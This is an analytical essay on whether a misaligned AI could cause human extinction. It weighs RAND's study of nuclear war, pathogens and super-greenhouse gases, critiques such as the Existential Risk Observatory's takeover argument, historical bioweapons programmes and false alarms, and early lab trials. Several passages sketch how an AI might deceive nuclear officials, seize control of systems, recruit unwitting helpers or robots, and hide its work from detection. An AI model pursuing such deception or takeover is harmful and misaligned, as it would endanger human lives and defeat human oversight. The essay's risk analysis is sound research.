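The team counted only human extinction, not the collapse of society. A year earlier, another RAND team, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), had assessed global catastrophic risks for the US government, and they included anything that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale. A nuclear war could easily meet that threshold and still leave billions of people alive, so the first team's doubts about extinction do not extend to global catastrophe.

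Vermeer's team examined how an AI might exploit three dangers commonly regarded as threats to humanity's existence: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. Vermeer describes the work as an analysis by three people, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, though The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) calls it a wargame. The team did not examine ordinary chemical weapons, but this is a small gap in a study of extinction, since such weapons harm only the people the substance reaches.

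A superintelligence might find a workable plan that three researchers missed. Their negative findings therefore deserve more trust where they rest on a physical limit than where the researchers couldn't think of a method. The number of warheads in the world, for example, doesn't depend on how intelligent the attacker is.

### Three routes to nuclear war

The RAND team considered three ways in which AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Any one of them would be enough, but The Sociable presents them as steps that must all happen.

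A government might deliberately give AI a role in its nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government will let a machine decide on a nuclear strike. An AI trusted with such decisions would have to withstand opponents who feed it manipulated data, and engineers have found this robustness very hard to achieve. There is also no data from past nuclear wars to train it on. These are good reasons to refuse, but a government that feared losing its chance to respond might accept the risk. The robustness argument also weakens as AI improves, because a superintelligence might be very hard to fool, and its owners might trust it for that reason.

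An AI might instead deceive the people authorized to use the weapons. The RAND report distinguishes "soft" disinformation, such as messages that convince leaders an enemy has left them no choice, from "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated technical data or signals. Keeping humans in charge would not prevent this, because they are the ones being deceived. But the AI would have to keep up the deception while officials checked the false information against other sources, and officials have caught false alarms before.

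The remaining route is unauthorised control, in which an AI gains control of nuclear systems that nobody meant it to control. According to the RAND report, such an AI would probably work through computer networks rather than physical equipment, at some future time when safeguards are weak.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, the team concluded that "at present" AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control systems have strict safeguards. This could change, they added, if states bring AI models into decision-making or if AI gains unauthorised access. The conclusion applies to conditions in 2025, which would have changed by the time a superintelligence existed.

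The team also concluded, Vermeer writes, that even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely not cause extinction. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland, and even the smokiest possible war would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs.

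The limits on reach and fallout would hold for any attacker, unless it could build many more warheads. The comparison with the asteroid is less convincing, because humans are large animals that depend on farming and a smaller disaster might be enough to wipe them out. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today. Whether a nuclear war could cause extinction depends mainly on how much food the survivors could find.

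### Famine after a nuclear war

Burning cities produce soot, which rain washes out within days or weeks if it stays low in the atmosphere. If the heat of the fires carries the soot into the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, it can stay there for years, blocking sunlight, cooling the surface and shortening growing seasons far from the fighting.

The best-known estimate of the resulting famine is by Lili Xia and colleagues, published in *Nature Food* in 2022. They modelled the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food would remain after each of six possible amounts of soot. In the mildest case, a limited war between India and Pakistan, about 250 million people would have no food by the end of the second year. Famine could kill more than two billion people after a larger war between the same two countries, and more than five billion after a war between the United States and Russia.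 The attacks themselves would kill about 360 million in the latter case.

Even that would leave at least as many people alive as in 1800. Australia and New Zealand do relatively well in the model because the cooling there is milder and they grow much more food than they eat.

Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops. These assumptions bias the estimate upward, because starving people would presumably try to adapt. The model also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, as well as the epidemics and fighting that would probably follow, and these omissions bias the estimate downward.

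The main scientific dispute is over how much soot would rise high enough to cause lasting cooling. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that little of the soot would. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, objected with two colleagues that the simulated area contained too little material to burn. A team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found in 2020 that the result depended heavily on the amount of fuel. If the cities contain enough, the soot rises high and cooling follows. Nobody can test this with a full-scale experiment, so the uncertainty is likely to remain large.

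The dispute over soot estimates matters a great deal for whether a regional war would be a global catastrophe, but very little for RAND's conclusion about extinction. Those who doubt the estimates expect fewer deaths, and even those who make the high estimates do not predict extinction. Overturning the conclusion would require showing that the famine models greatly underestimate deaths.

### How many people would have to die

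Vermeer writes that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If the minimum is 5,000 and the world's population is 8.1 billion, an attack would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to leave too few survivors. Each additional nine in that percentage cuts the number of survivors by a factor of ten.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors out of 8.1 billion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 810 million |
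| 99% | 81 million |
| 99.99% | 810,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,100 |
| 99.99994% | about 4,900 |

Vermeer gives the example of a pathogen that is 99.99% lethal, which would leave more than 800,000 people alive. His figure assumes that everyone catches it. A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed 1% of people would leave 81 million survivors, about 100 times as many.

The threshold of a few thousand survivors is probably too low for the world after such an attack. If 810,000 survivors were spread evenly, a city of a million people would have about 80 to 100 left, and many of them would not know how to grow food. The RAND report acknowledges that a small population in a collapsed society would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster, so extinction might follow even if enough people survived at first. However, the survivors of a pandemic would not be spread evenly. Many would live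 in isolated communities that had avoided infection and already had some experience of looking after themselves.

Even if humanity needed a million survivors to recover, 200 times the earlier threshold, an attack would still have to kill about 99.988% of people.

### Disease

Vermeer says in his article that the team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The report's conclusion is more guarded. According to The Sociable, the team could not determine whether the scenario presents a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the article might overestimate what the team found.

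Past plagues have killed enormous numbers of people without ending human societies. Vermeer thinks deliberate design could probably make disease far more lethal than anything in nature, but this is an expert's judgement about something nobody has done. He thinks the main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would cut themselves off from a pandemic that threatened the species, so the AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them another way.

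To do that, the AI would have to keep operating long after most of the people who maintain it had died or fled. According to the RAND study, the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down first.

RAND researchers thought an AI would need either human help or robots with general abilities to do the physical work. The Los Angeles Times notes that the report still had humans overseeing and carrying out the attack, so this case is better evidence about human misuse than about a misaligned AI acting by itself. An AI might be able to hire people without their knowing what they were contributing to. It is much harder to imagine it finding people to hunt down the last survivors, since those helpers would know what they were doing and have nothing to gain.

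Robots could remove this difficulty. Four months later, Vermeer and Lathrop examined them with two other colleagues in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), where they warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. They worry mostly about hostile states, terrorists and criminals who hijack other people's machines, but they include a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do any intellectual task a human can) among the possible attackers.

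The paper's count of robots combines mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones. Many of these could hurt people, but very few could repair a power line or replace a failed processor. The count is therefore fairly good evidence that an AI could act physically, but weak evidence that it could do without people. That second case would be stronger if there were large numbers of humanoid robots, and the paper cites a prediction that they could be in wide use within a decade. It recommends designing robots for narrow purposes, requiring certain levels of security and banning some combinations of abilities. If governments did this, an AI would find it harder to replace the people it had killed.

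### Heating the planet on purpose

The RAND team did not think ordinary climate change could cause extinction, even if an AI accelerated it, because people would move, as far as the poles if necessary. But industry can make greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide, some of which stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of these gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and said it could falsify their hypothesis.

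So the one case in which they were confident that extinction is physically possible does not involve a weapon in the usual sense. They were much less sure that AI would make any difference. An AI would have to direct chemical manufacturing on a very large scale while hiding its purpose, the production and the effects on the climate. The production would be hard to hide because factories need workers, materials and power. An AI might deceive a few factory managers for years, but it would also have to hide the planet's rapid warming from climate scientists, which would be difficult.

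The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, industrial chemicals common in refrigerators, is a partial precedent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses it as an analogy for the environmental costs of data centres. In 1974 scientists proposed that these chemicals might destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase them out in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which came into force in 1989. This shows that governments can stop the production of a harmful gas, but it took them fifteen years, even though nobody was trying to hide the chemicals' existence.

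So the team's hypothesis did not fully hold. Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but cannot be ruled out entirely.

### What an AI would need

The team identified four things an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not notice what it was doing.
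4. It would have to survive and keep operating without humans to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail without all four. He thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to. Such an AI might still fail, because the list describes only what is necessary.

The first requirement is the most debatable. The usual argument from instrumental convergence is that an AI would try to stop people from interfering with its goals. That might be a reason to attack governments, armies and AI companies, but a few thousand people on remote islands cannot switch off a data centre, so an AI that only wanted to prevent interference would have little reason to pursue them. This supports RAND's view that these weapons would cause extinction only if somebody aimed for it. It also suggests that an AI with more ordinary instrumental motives would be more likely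 to cause a global catastrophe, or to disempower humanity, than to kill everyone.

RAND's finding that extinction could not happen by accident applies only to the three cases the team examined. Those cases did not include an AI that already controlled the planet, which could make it uninhabitable as a side effect of something else it was doing. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable covers the Earth with power plants, and it would not have to care whether anyone was still alive.

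### Taking control without killing many people

A month later, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies threats to humanity's survival, replied to the RAND team in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argues that the team set the wrong test, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. The Netherlands, which had nine million inhabitants, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people by the Observatory's count, or about one in every 8,000. The Observatory adds that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it wanted.

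Applied to the whole world, the Rotterdam ratio would mean about a million deaths, compared with more than eight billion for extinction. But the ratio varies from case to case. German bombing killed roughly 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, a share of the population several times as large, and Britain did not surrender. The Dutch were also facing an invading army that had overrun much of their country and was threatening to bomb another city. They surrendered to avoid further attacks, which the Germans already had the soldiers and aircraft to carry out. A new AI would have to acquire something equivalent before it could make such a threat.

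The example also concerns only taking control, not keeping it. The Netherlands was free again five years later because powerful countries elsewhere were still fighting. If an AI controlled the entire world, nobody outside would be left to help, so the occupation could be much harder to end. But holding every country at once would also be much harder, and the occupation of one country doesn't show whether an AI could do it.

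The Observatory's argument shows that high survival rates are weak evidence of whether humanity would be disempowered. It gives weaker support to the claim that extinction would follow, because an AI in control would still need a reason to kill people who no longer threatened it, or a use for the planet that left no room for them.

The Observatory also objects that the RAND team never explained why an advanced AI would confine itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. It argues that three cases cannot establish the limits of what a superintelligence might do, and that the team was in effect trying to predict the plans of something far cleverer than its members. This is the same argument as the one about the stronger chess player, and it does not include a method of causing extinction that would work.

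Some readers made this complaint in the comments. One wanted the Observatory to give a concrete example of a plan that would work. Another said RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question and accused the Observatory of judging it by a different one. The author replied that an AI with sovereignty over a population could order some people to kill the rest, and that historical genocides required little technology. That is true of human rulers, but they already had followers when the killing began. The reply leaves open how an AI would get its first million followers, although the Observatory suggests it might use propaganda or pay people.

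The Observatory more fairly criticises RAND's presentation of its results, noting that the full report expresses more concern than the article. RAND treated two of the nuclear routes, deception and unauthorised control, as serious risks. Its only reason for not calling them existential was that it thought a single nuclear winter was unlikely to cause extinction. A reader concerned about a billion deaths, and not only about extinction, could reasonably find the full report alarming.

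### Other ways of mapping the danger

According to Chin, writers on sudden loss of control often argue that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence but leave out the physical steps. His paper tries to supply them by mapping six kinds of catastrophic AI risk as chains that run from a hazard through an event to a consequence. Human misuse of AI to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons has a separate chain. For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is its creation of biological weapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction.

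The map makes it easier to inspect the scenario's assumptions and see where people could intervene. Chin places most of the useful measures before the AI exists, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research. But he takes the steps from a work of fiction, says that some readers may find the exact pathway unrealistic, and gives no probabilities, so the map is not evidence that the scenario is likely.

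His historical parallel for a sudden takeover is the Chilean coup of September 1973, when the armed forces secretly organised against President Salvador Allende and overthrew him. Allende's party had gained votes only six months earlier, but he could do little once the military turned against him. The coup shows how quickly an established system can lose control to a force inside it. But the plotters already commanded the army, so the parallel is closest to scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which people hand their weapons and factories to the AI before it takes over.

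In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, Martin rates only catastrophes that result from human decisions about AI, leaving out takeovers by a misaligned AI. He rates war as moderately plausible and highly severe, which makes it the biggest threat in his analysis. He rates "decay", in which AI makes civilisation more fragile, as more plausible but less severe, and permanent totalitarian rule as less plausible. Among weapons, he considers bioweapons and cyberattacks the most worrying in the near term and puts advanced nuclear arms among the long-term risks.

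Martin scores individual scenarios from 1 to 10 for likelihood and, separately, for the chance of an existential catastrophe. He says the scores come from initial intuition and judgement rather than rigorous evidence, and are meant to help decide what to study next. They are too rough to multiply together or compare with RAND's findings. They are useful mainly as a reminder that AI could make a war with these weapons more likely even while doing exactly what its operators wanted.

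*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) is based on an exercise that also had human attackers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, ran the exercise with the Munich Security Conference in Munich in February 2025. Senior leaders had to respond to a fictional pandemic that an extremist group had caused with the help of AI. According to O'Prey and Teran's summary, more than 850 million people fell ill and 60 million died in the scenario.

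Those deaths amount to about 7% of the people infected and 0.7% of humanity. This would be one of the worst disasters in history, but it would fall far short of RAND's threshold for extinction. It would kill nearly sixty times as large a share of the population as the bombing of Rotterdam did. Yet a pandemic of unknown origin would not by itself give anyone control, because the victims would have nobody to surrender to.

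According to *Arma care ar putea distruge omenirea. Cum transformă inteligența artificială viitorul războaielor*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's account of an article in The Telegraph, the researchers involved judged the scenario a realistic threat and very plausible given current and near-future capabilities. They are specialists, so their opinion deserves some weight. But an exercise starts after the attack has succeeded, because its purpose is to see how leaders respond. The script set the number of deaths, so the exercise provides no independent evidence that AI would enable such an attack or that one would kill 60 million people.

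## What past weapons programmes, pandemics and false alarms show

Unlike scenarios, real attempts at such attacks had outcomes that no writer decided in advance. Over the past century, several governments and a few private groups have tried to make biological or chemical weapons, and warning systems have more than once falsely indicated a nuclear attack. No superintelligence was involved, so we can't learn from the record what one would do. But we can see what obstacles people faced and ask whether an AI would face them too. Most of the evidence concerns the third and fourth of the five conditions, which are obtaining physical means and succeeding despite people's efforts to stop the attack.

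### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, had offices in three other countries, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could avert, but later wanted to bring it about. Few terrorist groups want unlimited deaths, so Aum's aims were closer than most groups' to those of the AI in the scenarios.

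Between 1990 and 1993 the cult made several attacks with what it believed were biological weapons. The attacks are not known to have harmed anyone, and even members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed well. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never had a dangerous organism. He adds that even if it had obtained one, other problems would probably have stopped it.

The cult had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016).

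*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with key insiders, is the fullest study of the cult's weapons work. When the first edition came out, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference between the chemical and biological efforts in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). A trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The head of Aum's biological work had done doctoral studies in virology but lacked that feel for bacteria.

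He also worked for a very odd organisation. Members visited an archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia in the hope of finding uranium. After some arrests over a land purchase in 1990, it expected a police raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Bleek concludes that Aum's struggles had as much to do with bungling as with the difficulty of the task. Any attacker would face that difficulty, but others might not repeat Aum's mistakes, so a forecast depends on how much each contributed to the failure. Nobody can work that out from a single case.

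The authorities deserve little of the credit. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the underground.

### What states achieved

The Soviet Union ran by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. It began in the 1920s with diseases found in nature. Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the leadership started a second programme, based on genetic engineering, around 1972, as the country was signing a treaty that banned such weapons. Five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes took part, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Estimates of the total staff range from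 about 35,000 to more than 60,000.

Unlike Aum, the Soviet programme produced dangerous material in large amounts. An accidental release at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 68 people. Yet even this programme never finished or tested a version of its weapons for the largest Soviet intercontinental missiles. Historians could not establish whom the Soviet leaders meant to attack, or in what circumstances, according to FAS's summary of their book.

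Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and concluded that the main barrier to making bioweapons was knowledge. In the podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, from Hear This Idea, she describes a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s whose leading virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists from another facility training them. The Americans, who started with nobody to learn from, told her they had needed about two decades.

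Much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons is tacit. A biologist may say that cells look "happy" without being able to explain what that means, or may do something that makes an experiment work without noticing it. The skill is also specific to each organism, so a group that fails with one and switches to another starts almost from the beginning. *Analyzing knowledge production in Soviet bioweapons development*, a case study of a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough to make a weapon.

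Experts tend to forget how much they know. Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon, and he said that of course they could. When she asked him to go through the process from beginning to end, at each stage he mentioned something else they would have to know, and he finally conceded that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. An expert's quick answer about the ability condition may therefore be very different from a considered one.

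In her article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley puts almost as much weight on organisation. She argues that management and working conditions decide whether a programme succeeds, and that secrecy does particular harm because it stops people from sharing what they know. In the Soviet Union, the founder of the early programme fell victim to Stalin's purges in the late 1930s, and Zilinskas describes how the secret police arrested microbiologists to make them work as prisoners. A superpower could waste talent on that scale and still get results, but a small group could not.

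Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that only the Soviet Union and the United States ever succeeded in developing biological weapons, and that even their success was limited. This seems to leave out Japan, whose army attacked Chinese civilians with disease in the 1930s and 1940s. *Bioweapon.AI* (2026), an essay on the history of these weapons, quotes estimates of 30,000 to more than 500,000 deaths. Perhaps she means success at making a reliable military weapon, which is a higher standard. Crude methods can evidently kill very large numbers of people, at least when the attacker's army controls the territory and the victims have little medical care.

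### Why attacks are rare

*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts that after Aum's attack, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Biological terrorism, at least, has remained very rare. Olvera, who interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience, writes in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that it has killed people in only one attack since the 1980s. That attack was the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five.

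States have also been restrained. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* (2019) finds no major use of biological weapons since the Second World War, and apparently not even a close call. It suggests one reason related to ability, that the skills are hard to acquire, and two related to motive, that there is a taboo and that states that want a terrible weapon tend to prefer a nuclear one.

How much of the rarity of attacks comes from a lack of motive rather than a lack of ability depends on how many people could carry one out. Two experts estimated for Olvera how many people in American universities have the skill and access to misuse a virus's genetic code. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000, the other 40 to 70. If the higher estimate is right, thousands of people could have tried and almost none did, so attacks are rare mostly because capable people don't want to carry them out. If the lower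 one is right, the capable group may be too small to include anyone who wants to commit murder.

Olvera's practitioners say that the motive to use biological weapons is usually missing because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't aim a contagious disease or decide when it arrives, and protecting their own side would reveal the plan. Bombs and guns are cheaper, quicker and more predictable. A month after the attack in Tokyo, a handful of men killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City, about thirteen times as many as died in Tokyo.

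Some of these reasons apply to a misaligned AI more than others. An AI does not catch diseases, so it has less to fear from one that spreads out of control. It would respect the taboo only if its training had made it do so. It is hard to threaten an AI with nuclear retaliation because it has no country, although its data centres have physical locations that could be struck. But an AI that still depended on people would have good reason to avoid a weapon it could not control. It would also have the same alternatives as human attackers, and Olvera points out that AI makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier too.

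So the rarity of past attacks is reassuring about a superintelligence only to the extent that people lacked the ability to attack, because the unwillingness of people who could have attacked is very little evidence about an AI that wanted to.

### How many people a disease can kill

*Malicious Use*, part of an overview of catastrophic AI risks, puts the deaths from the Black Death at 200 million, which it equates to four billion today. Historians' estimates vary widely, and this is a high one. Even a much lower toll would show that a natural disease can kill a large share of humanity, though four billion deaths today would still leave about four billion survivors.

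Medieval Europeans did not know what caused the disease and could do little about it. Modern societies are better at treating diseases and making vaccines, but people now travel much more, so a new disease can spread faster. *Malicious Use* notes that the omicron variant of Covid-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its discovery.

People often doubt that any pandemic could come close to causing extinction because they think very lethal diseases spread less. People who are dead or very ill meet fewer others, so natural selection should favour milder strains. Something like this happened in Australia, where scientists released a virus in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common and the rabbits had begun to develop resistance, and Australia still has a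 large rabbit population.

Pathogens tend to evolve to become milder, but not always. Selection favours milder strains only as far as severe illness reduces the number of new infections. If most infections happen before the patient is seriously ill, a later death makes little difference to the spread. Milder strains can also still be very deadly. The myxoma virus strains that took over in Australia killed well over half of the rabbits they infected. Selection also takes time, during which many hosts can die.

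It would give even less protection against a designed disease at the start, because natural diseases show what evolution tends to produce, not everything that is possible. After its release, though, a designed disease would evolve like any other, and its maker could not direct how. People's behaviour would also work against the disease, because the more frightening a disease is, the more trouble people take to avoid one another. The RAND team saw self-isolating communities as the main obstacle to extinction by pathogen.

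It is uncertain whether anyone could design a disease much worse than natural ones. *Malicious Use* says it could be done, while Olvera notes that weapons based on engineered pathogens remain unproven. The Soviet programme spent nearly twenty years on genetic engineering with this sort of goal, but it sought strains an army could use. Armies generally want weapons they can direct at the enemy, so the programme's results are poor evidence of what someone who wanted a pandemic could achieve.

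### False alarms of nuclear attack

One route to nuclear war that RAND examined is an AI deceiving the people who control the weapons. Warning systems have already misled those people by accident several times.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that software that simulated an attack for a test had somehow got into the live display. It calls the usual story, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats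 that story. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

This false alarm was unusually convincing because the computer was showing a realistic simulated attack. The officers on duty cancelled the alert because neither the satellites nor the radars had detected any missiles, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains. People were also sceptical from the start because relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly calm at the time.

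In June 1980 a faulty chip put random 2s into messages that should have contained only zeros, and screens at some command posts showed first 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater (1980), the two senators who investigated, report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that every command post recognised the error within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The error happened again three days later, despite a correction to the software. The defence secretary called the situation "very serious" in a memo to President Carter, but expressed confidence in the "human safeguards" (US Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980).

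The best-known false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing. The probable cause was sunlight reflected from high clouds (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

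Podvig, interviewed by Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, disputes the common claim that Petrov saved the world. He says that Petrov was several levels below anyone who could order a launch, that false alarms were fairly common, and that the Soviet leadership would have given the final order only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If he is right, the case is less alarming than the popular account, and somewhat more reassuring about deception, because an AI that had fooled the satellites would still have had to produce an explosion.

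Evidence from a separate source stopped all three alarms. The American system used two kinds of sensor, satellites that detect a rocket's heat and radars that detect the object itself, so that one fault was unlikely to affect both. To deceive officials with a false alarm, an AI would have to falsify data from several systems at once, make the results agree, and keep this up while people telephoned one another to check. Intelligence would help, but the AI would also need access to each system.

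These cases offer only limited reassurance. The false alarms were accidents, whereas a deceiver could design a warning to be convincing and time it for when people already expected an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the American alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a crisis. The number of serious cases is also small. Hart and Goldwater counted four alerts in 1979 and 1980 that went as far as a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior commanders. If each had carried a one-in-five chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 41% chance that all four ended safely. The record may also be skewed towards safe outcomes, since a nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

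Governments can also weaken or remove these checks. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair thought that plans to launch while enemy missiles were still in the air had weakened the American checks by leaving less time to confirm an attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a partly automatic system that could pass launch orders to the missiles if the leadership was dead or out of reach. An AI would have to fool fewer people in a system that relied less on human judgement.

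These alarms are also better evidence about false signals than about false beliefs. In the autumn of 1983, Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer might be a cover for a real attack. They had misread NATO's intentions, an error that radar can't correct. No sensor had failed, and nobody was trying to deceive them. An AI that spent months feeding such suspicions would face much weaker checks than one that put imaginary missiles on a screen. But it would still have to turn suspicion into an order to launch, and the 1983 war scare never led to one.

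### What a superintelligence could supply

Sceptics conclude from this history that the obstacles are physical and social, so intelligence alone won't remove them. George Mason University (2024), summarising Ouagrham-Gormley's views, adds that AI and other new tools don't overcome the knowledge barrier, because using them requires new expertise. That seems right for a cult that buys an AI tool, but it is less convincing for a superintelligence, which would presumably have the expertise itself.

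*Bioweapon.AI* argues, on the contrary, that everything that went wrong in one of Aum's biological attacks came from gaps in knowledge that more expertise could have filled. The essay is about human attackers with AI help, but its argument applies more strongly to an AI that has the expertise itself. However, the argument suffers from hindsight, because a failed attempt reveals only the mistakes that people got far enough to make. Bleek thinks Aum would have made several more if it had got further.

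A superintelligence could very probably avoid the bungling, such as wasting time on earthquake machines or panicking over an arrest. It might also avoid much of the damage that secrecy does to an organisation, since copies of one AI could share everything they learned with each other and nobody else. This would remove a large part of what Ouagrham-Gormley calls organisational barriers, but only among the copies. Humans doing the physical work without knowing its purpose would be at least as cut off from one another as the staff of a secret weapons programme, and probably more.

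Tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people can't put into words, is the hardest part of the dispute to settle, because an AI need not learn from words. Computers already recognise faces, which people also do without being able to explain how. But an AI would have to learn laboratory skills from somebody's practice or its own. That would take recordings, sensors and many attempts in a real laboratory, and nobody has recorded most of what skilled laboratory workers do. Experiments with current models have begun to measure how much AI advice helps beginners with laboratory work, but they can't show how quickly a superintelligence would learn to manage without an experienced person.

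The American programme must have spent a lot of its two decades waiting for results, and an AI would have to wait too, however skilled it was. It would also need equipment, supplies and somewhere to keep them. These constraints are the sceptics' strongest argument, but they apply mainly to a new AI with only a network connection, and much less to one that already has factories and robots, as in *AI 2027*.

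Detection is another obstacle, but past cases suggest it is unreliable. The Japanese police had samples from Aum's building but did not test them. The Soviet Union hid the full extent of its programme for nearly two decades, until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992 and told Western governments about it. An AI that depended on human staff would run the same risk of exposure, because any of them might work out what they were doing and talk. If it used only robots, people would have to discover the work from outside.

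## Experiments with current AI models on biology, chemistry and nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to use current AI models to study how far an AI's advice would have got Aum Shinrikyo and what an AI would do with a nuclear arsenal, neither of which we can learn from past weapons programmes. They have given beginners a laboratory and a chatbot, tested models on virology, built viruses that an AI designed, and put models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers. In the nuclear games the model makes the decisions itself, but most of the work on biology and chemistry is about human misuse, so it bears mainly on the first of the five conditions, the ability to plan and direct an attack.

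### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers assigned five tasks to 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Three of the tasks form a core sequence representing the main steps in building a virus from its genetic code. The participants worked with a type of virus not known to cause disease.

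Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants had access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers so that the study could measure how much they could help, not how often they refused. Everyone worked alone for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Nobody taught them the procedures or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

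Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against five (6.6%) in the internet group.

The trial had too few successes to show whether the AI helped. With only nine in total, chance could easily have produced this difference or hidden a real one. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and also with AI more than doubling it. The team had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had also guessed too high. If AI really doubled the odds of success, about nine people in the AI group would have been expected to finish, instead of the five who did. A trial of this size would have detected an effect that large only about 36% of the time, so the result doesn't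 rule it out.

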